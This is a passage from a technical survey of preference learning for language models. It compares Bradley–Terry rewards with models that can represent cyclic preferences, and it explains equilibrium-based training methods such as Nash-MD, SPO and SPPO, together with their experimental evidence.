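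The trained model separates the parts less cleanly. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero, but Huang and colleagues measured an average of (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model. They acknowledge that the vectors may also encode some of the ranking. The size of the vector part is therefore a poor measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

The separate reward makes a dominant output easy to represent. If the vector part can contribute at most 1 to the log-odds in either direction, a reward lead of 3 guarantees log-odds of at least 2, or a win probability of at least 88%. HRC with two cyclic coordinates is in effect a four-coordinate GPM in which one pair of coordinates must have the form (r, 1). An ordinary four-coordinate GPM can represent everything this HRC can, so any advantage of HRC should come from easier learning.

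### Accuracy on constructed cycles

Both teams built their tests of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings of each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Zhang and colleagues looked for three answers to the same prompt where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on some quality. They labelled each pair by the quality that continued the cycle, which produced four datasets of 216 to 363 cases.

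With Gemma 2B as the base model, GPM predicted every preference correctly in all four datasets. The Bradley–Terry model scored 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the other three. Zhang and colleagues compare this performance to random guessing, which is too harsh. A single reward function can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest possible score is 67% if the test covers all three equally, and three of the four results are close to that.

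The tests used different pairs from the training data but not new prompts, so they are good evidence that GPM can represent cycles but weak evidence that it can predict them in unfamiliar text. The cycles are also artificial, because the researchers created them by switching criteria between comparisons, and no judge had to have cyclic preferences.

Huang and colleagues built a similar "cycle" test and a "dominant plus cycle" test, which adds a fourth answer that beats the other three on all the chosen qualities. The second test has six comparisons per prompt, three with the dominant answer and three within the cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle.

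HRC completed the first stage faster than a four-coordinate GPM and finished with higher accuracy. The two-coordinate GPM failed to learn the cycle, which is consistent with the proof. It can get at most five of the six comparisons right (83%), the same limit as an ordinary reward. The test supports adding a separate reward when a dataset contains both a clear ranking and cycles, but it does not show how often real datasets contain both.

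### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two prepared answers, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it picks the best of four. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the 2025 results from Zhang and colleagues and the 2026 results from Huang and colleagues. Both teams trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs.

| Base model | Preference model | RewardBench (2025) | RewardBench (2026) | RewardBench 2 (2026) |
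|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry | 74.9 | 79.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemma 2B | GPM, two coordinates | 80.3 | 81.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2B | GPM, four coordinates | 80.4 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HRC, two cyclic coordinates | – | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.6 | 90.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPM, two coordinates | 91.4 | 91.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPM, four coordinates | 91.6 | 91.1 | 69.7 |
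| Llama 3.1 8B | HRC, two cyclic coordinates | – | 91.8 | 71.0 |

The largest reported advantage for GPM comes mostly from a weak baseline. In the 2025 results, a six-coordinate version on Gemma beat Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points. When Huang and colleagues retrained the Bradley–Terry model, it scored 4.9 points higher, which reduced GPM's best lead to 1.2 points. On RewardBench 2, GPM ranged from 0.6 points below Bradley–Terry to 0.5 above it. HRC beat Bradley–Terry throughout, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

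Modeling cycles probably explains little of these gains. The benchmarks label some answers as better or correct and the rest as worse, so a single reward could in principle score the better answers higher on every question. Technical choices also affect the scores by similar amounts. For example, removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised the two-coordinate GPM on Gemma from 80.3% to 81.8%. In HRC on Llama, removing it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 1.0 point with two cyclic coordinates but raised it by 0.6 points with four.

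Huang and colleagues emphasize the "Ties" category, where several answers are equally correct. On Llama, HRC scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry 73.53%. Scores in this category differ by multiples of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 questions, so HRC led by one question. A single reward function can also handle ties, without cyclic preferences, by giving the correct answers nearly equal scores.

Joint predictors show no consistent advantage either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists results from DeepSeek for two 27-billion-parameter models, one that read pairs and one that used a Bradley–Terry reward. The pair model scored higher on RewardBench (87.1% to 81.7%) but lower on the average of three other benchmarks (62.9% to 64.3%). The paper leaves RewardBench out of its preferred average because the benchmark's test material is known to have leaked into training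 data.

Representing cycles adds little accuracy when preferences are mostly transitive. A single reward function must get at least one comparison wrong in every cyclic triple, but it can get the other two right. The highest strict rate of cycles for GPT-4-Turbo in the previous section was 2.9% of triples. At that rate, removing those errors would improve accuracy on the triples by only about 1 percentage point. The gain could be larger where Bradley–Terry misorders outputs even though there is no cycle, as it did for the five labellers.

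### The cost in data

A reward model can learn about one comparison from others. If A often beats C and B rarely does, A probably beats B. A model that allows any probability for every pair cannot make this inference without further assumptions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simple case where a reward does describe the preferences and judges compare every pair of K outputs equally often. The bound on the largest error is about √K times as large when the trainer estimates each pair separately.

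Suppose ten outputs are equally good and each of the 45 pairs gets 25 judgements, 1,125 in total. Estimating each pair's preference probability from its own 25 judgements gives a typical error of 10 percentage points. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the judgements together, which reduces the error to about 4.5 points. This matters in training because a policy can exploit overestimated probabilities, just as it can exploit an overestimated reward.

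However, more data cannot correct a reward that has the wrong form. For the three raters, the Bradley–Terry fit to equally sampled pairs stays 17 points off no matter how many judgements are collected. Estimating each pair separately gives a typical error of the same size with eight judgements per pair, and a smaller error with more. Preference data usually has only one judgement per pair, so the reward has the smaller error unless the cycle is much stronger.

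Real networks fall between these extremes, because they generalise from one text to similar ones even when their outputs are vectors or joint predictions. Limiting GPM to a few coordinates also forces it to share information between pairs. With enough coordinates, it can fit cycles produced by chance as easily as real ones. A trainer can test whether a vector model has learned anything from the cycles in its data by collecting new judgements of the same pairs and checking whether the model predicts them better than a single reward does.

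## Training toward an equilibrium instead of a maximum reward

A preference model predicts the result of any comparison, but a trainer still has to decide which output the policy should produce. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. Whichever output the policy produces, judges would usually prefer one of the others. A reward fitted to equally sampled pairs ranks A first, because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, against 55% for C and 35% for B. Yet a policy that always produces A loses to C 70% of the time.

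### A policy that no other policy beats

The policy can avoid losing by varying its output. If it produces A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, its win rate against a rival that always produces A is

1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 70% = 50%

The first term uses 50% because A against itself counts as a tie. The same calculation gives 50% against B and against C. Any rival can only mix these three outputs, so no rival wins more than half the time. A policy with this property is an equilibrium policy.

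In a cycle of three, each output's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose B's win rate against C is 10 points above an even split, C's against A is 20 points above, and A's against B is 40 points above. The shares of A, B and C are then in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

Munos and colleagues define the equilibrium policy for any number of outputs as

π* = the policy π that maximises min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

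where P(π beats π′) is the win rate averaged over inputs. In words, the trainer looks for the policy whose win rate against its most awkward opponent is as high as possible.

The idea comes from voting theory, where a maximal lottery picks the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Dudík and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2015 under the name von Neumann winner, for learners that choose options by comparing them.

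John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that an equilibrium policy always exists. By the theorem, if one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, a player can guarantee the same result whether they commit to a strategy before or after the opponent does. If no policy could guarantee a win rate of at least 50%, some single opponent would therefore win more than half the time against every policy, including an exact copy of itself. That is impossible, because a policy wins exactly half the time against its own copy.

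The argument requires that any mixture of available policies is also available. A table of probabilities meets this condition, but a neural network may not be able to reproduce the average of two policies it can represent. Without the condition, there may be no equilibrium. In the earlier example, policies P, Q and R beat one another in a circle, so there is no equilibrium if training is limited to those three, even though always producing the output numbered 9 would be one if it were allowed.

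When a single reward function describes the preferences, the equilibrium policy always produces the output with the highest reward, just as a reward-maximising policy without a KL penalty would.

### When the equilibrium mixes outputs

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium mixes outputs if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle among some outputs is therefore not enough to make the equilibrium random.

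If a majority prefers A to each other output, the only equilibrium is to always produce A, because that policy never loses and any policy that sometimes produces something else loses to it. Conversely, always producing A can be an equilibrium only if A wins at least half of its comparisons with each alternative. If there are no ties, A is then the Condorcet winner.

A mixed equilibrium needs at least three outputs. If a policy mixed only A and B, and A beat B, a rival that always produced A would tie when the policy produced A and win when it produced B.

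In the earlier proof, every output beats all those in lower tiers, so the equilibrium also never uses outputs from below the top tier. If a policy gave some probability to the lower tiers, a rival could play the equilibrium of the top tier alone. The rival would win at least half the time against the policy's top-tier outputs and more than half against the rest, so the policy could not be an equilibrium.

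Adding a bad output to the comparisons therefore does not change the equilibrium, but it can change which output a Bradley–Terry fit ranks first. Munos and colleagues add that the probability that a person prefers one output to another does not depend on which outputs the judges compared, whereas a fitted reward does. They acknowledge that with limited data a preference model will still be more accurate for some pairs than for others.

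They also argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three groups each care about one comparison and choose at random in the other two. Group 1 prefers B to A, group 2 prefers A to C, and group 3 prefers C to B. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium produces A, B and C with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while a policy that maximises a fitted reward always produces A. If group 1 grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the equilibrium moves slightly, to 32%, 32% and 36%. The reward-maximising policy switches from always producing A to always producing B.

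The preferences in the example form a cycle, and the equilibrium is much less stable without one. If the share of people who prefer A to B falls from 51% to 49%, the equilibrium switches from always producing A to always producing B, and so does a reward-maximising policy.

### Nash-MD

The equilibrium is easy to calculate for three outputs, but a language model has far too many. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard method of optimising probabilities in small steps. It looks for the equilibrium of a game in which both players pay a KL penalty:

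P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty weakens the equilibrium's guarantee, because a rival can now beat the equilibrium policy, but only by moving further from the reference policy than the equilibrium policy does. In the opening example, suppose the reference policy produces all three outputs equally often and β is 0.1. The equilibrium policy then produces A, B and C about 28%, 20% and 52% of the time, and a rival that always produces C beats it 54% of the time.

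Each round of Nash-MD has three steps:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy π_t with the reference policy. The opponent's probability for y is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ), where η is the step size.
2. Find each output's win rate against this opponent.
3. Set the new policy's probability for y proportional to the opponent's probability for y times exp(η × win rate).

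Suppose the current policy gives the first of two outputs a probability of 80%, the reference policy gives it 20%, and ηβ is 0.1. The opponent then produces that output about 75% of the time. The new policy starts from 75% and moves toward whichever output wins more often.

The pull toward the reference policy matters because a policy that only chases its current weaknesses can go round in circles. If it mostly produces A, then C has the highest win rate and gains probability. Once C dominates, B gains, and then A again. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD settles down, and that the final policy itself approaches the penalised equilibrium. After T rounds with a suitable schedule of shrinking steps,

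KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β² · (T + 1))

For β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds. Convergence may be faster in practice, but the formula implies that a weak penalty makes the equilibrium harder to reach.

A similar method uses the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. Shani and colleagues proved that its final policy also converges, but their bound on the speed, unlike the one for Nash-MD, depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy. For a language model with 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, that probability is so small that the guarantee has little practical value.

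The proof assumes that the trainer can set every output's probability separately and knows every win rate exactly. With a language model, Munos and colleagues use samples instead. The current policy writes y, the opponent writes y′, and the preference model compares them. The update multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) by

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Subtracting 1/2 reduces noise without changing the average update, much as the average-reward baseline did in the translation experiments. The convergence proof does not cover this version. Sampling from the opponent is also approximate, because making the mixed probabilities sum to 1 would require adding them up over every possible output.

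### SPO

Swamy and colleagues drop the separate opponent. In their algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the policy competes against its own samples:

1. The current policy writes several outputs for the same input.
2. A preference model or a judge compares each output with the others.
3. Each output's reward is the share of these comparisons that it wins.
4. The trainer updates the policy with PPO or a similar method, then returns to the first step.

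SPO does give each output a numerical reward, but that reward depends on what else the policy currently produces. In the opening example, a policy that produces all three outputs equally often gives A the highest reward (57%, compared with 53% for C and 40% for B). As A becomes more common, C's reward rises. When the policy produces A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C's reward is 57.5% and A's is 55%.

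SPO compares every pair of outputs, which takes a lot of computation when a language model judges each pair. For tasks without inputs, such as controlling a simulated robot, Swamy and colleagues reduce the computation by comparing each new attempt with a queue of recent ones. They point out that this shortcut fails for language models because outputs for different inputs can't be compared with one another.

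An equilibrium normally involves two players, but here the trainer needs only one policy. If two copies of a policy start out identical and use the same learning rule, they face the same task and therefore stay identical.

SPO guarantees that no rival policy beats the average of all the policies during training by much, provided the learning rule has low regret. Low regret means that over many rounds the policy does almost as well as the best fixed policy would have done against the same opponents. In SPO, the opponent in every round is the current policy, so the learner's win rate is always exactly 50%, and no fixed rival could have averaged much more than 50% against the whole sequence of policies. The same limit applies against the average policy, because a rival's result against it equals the rival's average result against the sequence.

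The theorem guarantees little about the last policy in the sequence, which may still be cycling. To use the average policy, a developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each output. Swamy and colleagues instead keep the version that does best on validation data, a choice the theorem does not cover. They note that a different learning rule, optimistic mirror descent, has guarantees for the final policy.

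SPO can also be slow in the worst case. If each whole output is treated as a single action, with outputs of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, one bound guarantees that every rival's win rate is below 55% only after more than 6 million rounds. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error provably falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Using SPO where an ordinary reward would have worked may therefore slow training only a little.

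### SPPO

SPO leaves the policy update to a general reinforcement learning method. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed SPPO, which turns the update into a regression, so that the model learns to predict target numbers. The starting point is the exact form of SPO's update for a table of outputs:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives

log [π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z(x)

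Z(x) is again a sum over every possible output, but it has a simple approximation. The average win rate of the policy's outputs against the policy itself is always 1/2, so for small steps log Z(x) is close to η/2. The trainer can then sample outputs from the current policy, estimate their win rates against one another, and minimise

loss = (log [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − η · [P(y beats π_t) − 1/2])²

With η = 1, an output that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target of 0.3, which multiplies its probability by 1.35. An output that wins 30% has a target of −0.2, which multiplies its probability by 0.82. Each sampled output has its own target, whereas DPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs.

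If the regression were exact, each round would be a round of SPO, and the theorem from Swamy and colleagues would guarantee that the average policy converges, but not that the final one does. With a real network, there are also errors from the regression, the estimated win rates and the approximation of Z(x).

### Majorities, noise and the spread of preferences

The theorem about Condorcet winners concerns the true preferences, but a trainer has only estimates of them. In 2025, Shi led follow-up work with Liu and colleagues on whether such methods still respect majorities when the preferences are noisy. With 100 judgements of a pair that truly splits 51% to 49%, the less popular output comes out ahead about two times in five. When that happens, the equilibrium always produces the output that most people like less.

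Such mistakes do little harm, however. If every estimated probability is within 2 percentage points of the truth, the estimated equilibrium wins at least 48% of the time against any rival, even if it picks the wrong winner in a close contest.

When preferences form a cycle, an output's share of the equilibrium can fall as people come to like it more. Suppose that in the opening example judges preferred A to B only 60% of the time instead of 90%. The equilibrium would then produce A, B and C with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Raising A's win rate over B to 90% cuts A's share from 25% to 14%, while C's share more than doubles. The policy needs more of C because C beats A, which is now a stronger opponent. This defence makes less sense as a way to give people what they like, since the only change in their opinions favoured A.

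The equilibrium also fails to reproduce the spread of opinion. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium policy always produces A, the same preference collapse that affects a reward-maximising policy. Liu and colleagues emphasise that mixed equilibria preserve minority preferences, but this requires that there be no Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. They argue that such winners are rare, but their argument concerns small panels of judges.

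A KL penalty spreads probability across outputs, but the probabilities don't generally match the share of people who prefer each output. With two outputs, A and B, the odds of A at the penalised equilibrium are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((P − 1/2)/β), where P is the share of people who prefer A and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy produces both outputs equally often and 60% of people prefer A, β = 0.247 gives A a probability of 60%. When 90% prefer A, the same β gives it only 83%.

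Scoring each comparison by its log-odds instead of its probability would fix this example, because with β = 1 the policy would match both figures. But unanimous judgements would then overwhelm the penalty, as they do in DPO.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object to seeking an equilibrium because an equilibrium policy prepares for the worst possible opponent, and they doubt that such pessimism is always appropriate for a language model. Their doubt is reasonable when the alternative is known. If users of the model in the opening example would otherwise get B, always producing A wins 90% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins only 50%. The equilibrium policy is easier to defend when nobody knows what the alternative will be. Gölz and colleagues also gave an argument for equilibrium training that doesn't depend on opponents, which is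 that it loses the least average satisfaction in the worst case they analyze.

### A leader and a follower

An equilibrium that mixes outputs gives different answers to the same question, which can be a drawback when users expect consistency. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. A leader produces an output y. A follower sees y and tries to produce an output y′ that people prefer to it:

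max over π, min over ω of the average of P(y beats y′), with y from π(y|x) and y′ from ω(y′|x, y)

This is a Stackelberg game. Pásztor and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the solution unique. Without the penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises. The follower sees the leader's actual output, so the leader can't hide it by randomising.

In the opening example, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader's win rates are then 30% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C, so it always produces C. This gives users a consistent first answer, but the leader is easier to beat than the equilibrium policy, since a rival that always produces B beats it 60% of the time.

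Voting theorists call the leader's rule the Simpson–Kramer method. It picks the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest, which can be an option that loses to all the others. Take the three raters' rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, each held by a third of the population, and add a fourth output D. In every group, 45% of people rank D first and 55% rank it last. D loses to each of the other outputs by 55% to 45%, but A, B and C each lose to one of the others by 67% to 33%, so the leader produces D. That may be a decent choice, since more people rank D first than any other output, but a majority prefers each of the other outputs to D. The equilibrium policy produces A, B and C equally often and never produces D.

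The follower is useful after training because it can improve on an answer that the user rejects. Suppose the population consists of the three equal groups without D, and a user wants A, which one group ranks first. Independent samples from the equilibrium policy include A 56% of the time after two attempts and 70% after three. If the leader starts with a random output and the follower responds to each previous answer, the figures are 67% and 100%, because each response moves to the next answer in the cycle.

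This advantage comes from not repeating outputs. Showing the user all three in random order would also give 67% and 100%. The follower might still help with real text, where avoiding a repeated idea is harder than avoiding an identical sentence. The follower does not help a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the leader produces A, and the follower's best reply is also A, because B would win only 40% of the time.

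Pásztor and colleagues train both players at the same time but update the follower in larger steps, so that it keeps up with changes in the leader. One language model can play both parts. When it plays the follower, its input is the conversation with the leader's answer and a request to improve that answer. The known guarantee for this algorithm covers only the average policies.

A newer algorithm has a guarantee for the final ones. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* uses a leader and a follower to search for comparisons on which several preference models disagree, but its theory covers any game of this form. For a game about preferences, it gives the exact solution with KL penalties β_F for the follower and β_L for the leader:

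ω*(y′|x, y) = ω_ref(y′|x, y) · exp(P(y′ beats y) / β_F) / Z_F(x, y)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · Z_F(x, y)^(−β_F/β_L) / Z_L(x)

The follower favours outputs that beat y. Z_F is large when many plausible outputs beat y, so the leader avoids choosing such a y. The paper's algorithm moves both players toward this solution and, like Nash-MD, mixes each player's policy with its reference policy at every step. The paper proves that, in the tabular case, the remaining divergence shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

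### A Markov chain over outputs

Koriyama and Liang apply a follower over and over. Starting from an output y, they move to another output y′ with probability

T(y′|y) = π_ref(y′) · exp(U(y, y′)) / Z(y)

where U measures how strongly people prefer y′ to y. If U is the win probability divided by β_F, this is exactly the penalised follower above, provided that the follower's reference policy ignores the leader's output. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. Its solution is the stationary distribution, the mixture of outputs that a further step leaves unchanged.

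Suppose U is the log-odds of the preference and the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often. When the chain is at A, the relative weights are 1 for staying, 1/9 for moving to B and 7/3 for moving to C, so it stays 29% of the time, moves to B 3% of the time and moves to C 68% of the time. In the long run, it produces A about 36% of the time, B about 24% and C about 40%.

The next table compares this with two other solutions for the same preferences and reference policy, with β = 1 and log-odds instead of win probabilities. The reward in the first row is each output's average log-odds.

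| Solution (rounded) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward with a KL penalty | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Equilibrium with a KL penalty | 37% | 19% | 45% |
| Markov chain | 36% | 24% | 40% |

The reward solution favours A, while the other two solutions account for C beating A. Koriyama and Liang prove that all three coincide when the log-odds are exact differences in reward. When the cyclic remainder is small, the equilibrium and the Markov chain make almost the same correction to the reward solution.

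The chain always converges to a single stationary distribution, whatever the preferences. If δ is the size of the cyclic part (the largest error left after fitting U as well as possible with separate terms for y and y′), each step multiplies the distance to the stationary distribution by at most

min(1 − e^(−2δ), δ)

Here the distance is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. In the example, δ is 1.15 and the factor is 0.90, so 20 steps leave at most 12% of the initial distance. When a reward fits perfectly, δ is 0 and one step is enough. The trainer doesn't need to know δ, but the method Koriyama and Liang give, which reaches the equilibrium at a similar speed, requires it to choose the step size.

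They also find that, for small δ, the first step from the reference policy almost reproduces the reward solution and the second adds the main correction for cycles. A developer who collects comparisons in rounds might therefore get most of the benefit from two rounds. The evidence is a mathematical analysis and a simulation of 20 outputs in which the predicted corrections were accurate.

The chain's solution is not an equilibrium, so a rival can beat it more than half the time. In the example, a rival that always produces C wins 55% of the time. The chain is appealing in practice because the trainer has to build only one component, a model that takes an output and samples a better one. But training that model is a substantial problem, and the convergence theorem assumes an exact solution to it.

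### Several criteria at once

Cycles often arise because judges weigh several qualities at once, so a trainer might ask for a separate judgement on each. But then every policy may lose to some other policy on at least one criterion.

Suppose translation A is always more accurate and translation B is always shorter. A policy that produces each half the time wins only 25% of comparisons on accuracy against a rival that always produces A, and 25% on brevity against one that always produces B. No other policy has a better worst case. But if the rival had to choose first, the policy could copy it and win 50% on both criteria. Because the order of play matters, the minimax theorem no longer applies, and neither does the proof that a policy can find the equilibrium by playing against itself.

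Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, build on the Blackwell winner, which Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2020 and named after the statistician David Blackwell. It is the policy whose lowest win rate, over all criteria and all opponents, is as high as possible. Here that is the half-and-half policy, with its 25%. Zhang and colleagues worry that such a powerful opponent can make every policy look bad, even when some are clearly better than others. They therefore charge the opponent for moving away from the reference policy. The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner is the policy that maximises

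V(π) = min over k and π′ of [P_k(π beats π′) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)]

where P_k is the win rate on criterion k. When β is close to 0, the policy has to prepare for any opponent that the reference policy could produce. When β is large, the opponent is almost the reference policy itself. In the example, with a reference policy that produces both translations equally often, the best achievable V rises from 0.25 without a penalty to 0.32 for β = 0.1 and 0.47 for β = 1.

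The penalty also gives the opponent's best strategy an exact formula, so the trainer doesn't have to train an opponent. On criterion k, the minimum over opponents is

−β log E[exp(−P_k(π beats y′) / β)], with y′ sampled from π_ref

Their algorithm, PROSPER, uses this formula in four steps for each input:

1. The current policy and the reference policy each write several outputs, and a judge compares them on every criterion.
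2. The trainer finds the criterion with the lowest value of the formula.
3. Outputs from both policies get a score for how well they do on that criterion against the reference outputs, with more weight on the ones that the current policy finds hardest to beat.
4. A regression changes the log-ratio between two outputs' probabilities in proportion to the difference in their scores.

The last step resembles SPPO, but using the difference between two outputs cancels the unknown sum Z(x), as in DPO.

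A maximum-entropy Blackwell winner exists even if preferences are cyclic on every criterion, and the trainer never has to decide how much accuracy to trade for brevity. But always training on the weakest criterion is also a judgement about importance. If a checklist for a medical summary includes both correct dosages and tidy formatting, and the model does slightly worse on formatting, the next update for that input will concentrate on formatting.

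## Training experiments that compare rewards with preference games

The guarantees for equilibrium training assume exact win rates and a separate probability for every output. No language model meets either condition, so only experiments can show whether this training produces better policies than maximising a reward. An ideal experiment would train two copies of a model with different objectives but the same judgements, samples and computation. Experiments on simulated robots come close to this, but those on language models usually change several things at once.

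### Simulated control tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on tasks where a program could compare any two attempts. The baseline fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to such comparisons and kept updating it as the policy changed. Both methods used the same learning algorithm and policy networks of the same size, so they differed only in how they scored an attempt.

The first test had three options and three groups of judges. Each group ranked the options consistently, but the groups' combined preferences formed a cycle. For example, if 40% of judges rank the options ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, the equilibrium policy produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A reward fitted to pairs sampled equally often ranks B first, although 65% of judges prefer A to B. SPO came very close to the equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while the reward-based policy typically settled on a single option.

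The theory predicts SPO's success, so the baseline's failure is more informative. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model might also reach the equilibrium on average if the trainer updates it often enough with the policy's latest outputs. Frequent updates were not enough here, possibly because a policy that has settled on one option generates no new comparisons with the others.

In a second cyclic test, a simulated four-legged robot walked across a plane. An attempt lost to any attempt that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, the attempt that ended further from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium should spread attempts evenly around the centre. During training, the robot's final position kept moving round a circle of radius 10, so the average over training resembled the equilibrium, as expected from SPO's theorem. The policy at any single point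 in training probably would not, because a rival that stopped slightly further round the circle would beat it.

The reward model also did poorly when preferences depended on timing. The judge preferred attempts that earned more points, provided that the points from the last quarter of the attempt stayed within a cap. If the cap is 50, a robot that earns points at a steady rate can collect at most 200 without exceeding it. A robot that earns 100 in each of the first three quarters and 50 in the last collects 350. SPO consistently scored above the steady-rate limit, while the reward-based policy often didn't.

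The baseline's reward model scored each moment from the robot's current state and action, then added up the scores, which causes the same problem as the token rewards in the earlier news-summary example. A single reward for the whole attempt could represent these preferences exactly, so this result is not evidence against giving each attempt a single number, and SPO's advantage here may not carry over to text.

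When a true reward determined every comparison, SPO learned as well as the baseline or better. It used about 1 million judgements in these tests and the baseline used 2.5 million, though the researchers had not tried to minimise either number. Such preferences suit a reward model perfectly, so the result suggests that dropping the reward model does little harm when judgements are free and always correct. Human judgements cost money and are sometimes wrong, and a million is about 15 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summarisation experiments.

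When some comparisons were flipped at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-model baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors across many similar attempts, whereas SPO relies on the share of wins in a small set of comparisons. If 20% of judgements are wrong, a win rate from ten comparisons has a typical error of 13 percentage points.

The problem could be worse for language models, where only outputs for the same input can be compared. With four outputs per input, each output gets three comparisons, and the typical error rises to 23 points. A trained preference model might average out the errors as a reward model does, but Swamy and colleagues queried the judge directly, so their experiments don't show whether it would.

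### Nash-MD on summarisation

Munos and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Reddit posts from the 2020 summarisation experiments. They trained a preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 comparisons. They then trained several smaller policies from the same starting model for 10,000 steps each.

The game-based policies differed mainly in the weight of the reference policy, here the starting model, in the opponent's mixture. With a weight of 0 the policy plays against itself, and with a weight of 1 it plays against the starting model. The table gives each policy's score against the reward-trained policy, according to two judges.

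| Reference weight in the opponent | Training preference model, with KL terms | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 45.0% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model) | 16.7% | 14.8% |

PaLM 2, a much larger language model, served as the judge in place of humans. Its figures have a sampling error of up to 2.3 points, so only the policies with weights of 0.125 and 0.375 clearly beat the reward-trained policy. Four more policies, trained with a variant that averages the model's past parameters, scored between 32.0% and 51.0%.

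The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. With the preference model used in training as judge, nine of the twelve game-based policies scored above 50% against the reward-trained policy. With PaLM 2 as judge, only five did, two of them by a point or less. Part of the drop may come from game-based policies that learned to exploit the preference model's errors, which the reward-trained policy could not do because it was trained against a different model.

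But the two columns also measure different things. The first adjusts the win rate for how far each policy has moved from the starting model, with a penalty of 0.008 per unit of KL divergence. If the reward-trained policy's divergence were 20 units larger than its rival's, this adjustment alone would add 16 points to the rival's score.

The best result, 59.8%, does not isolate the effect of the game either. The preference model agreed with human judgements slightly more often than the reward model did (about 78% compared with 76%), so the game-based policies learned from a better signal. The 59.8% is also the best of twelve results, which makes a lucky result more likely. The scores for weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 were 60%, 52% and 56%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs had some influence. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult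 and that they did not aim to show that either approach is better.

### A fixed opponent and a moving one

The policy that always played against the starting model allows a closer comparison because, like IPO, it in effect maximised a fixed reward, the win rate against one policy. It was trained with the same preference model, KL penalty and number of steps as the other Nash-MD policies, but it did much worse. According to PaLM 2, it lost to the self-play policy 79% of the time and to the best Nash-MD policy 84% of the time.

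Cycles are probably not the reason, because the policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward beat it 85% of the time, and that reward can't represent cycles either. A more likely reason is that a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose two summaries beat the starting model's 97% and 99% of the time. Their rewards differ by only 0.02, although the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges would prefer the second summary to the first 75% of the time. Once a policy easily beats its opponent, further improvement barely raises its reward. If the opponent improves along with the policy, the win rate stays low enough for better outputs to earn noticeably higher rewards.

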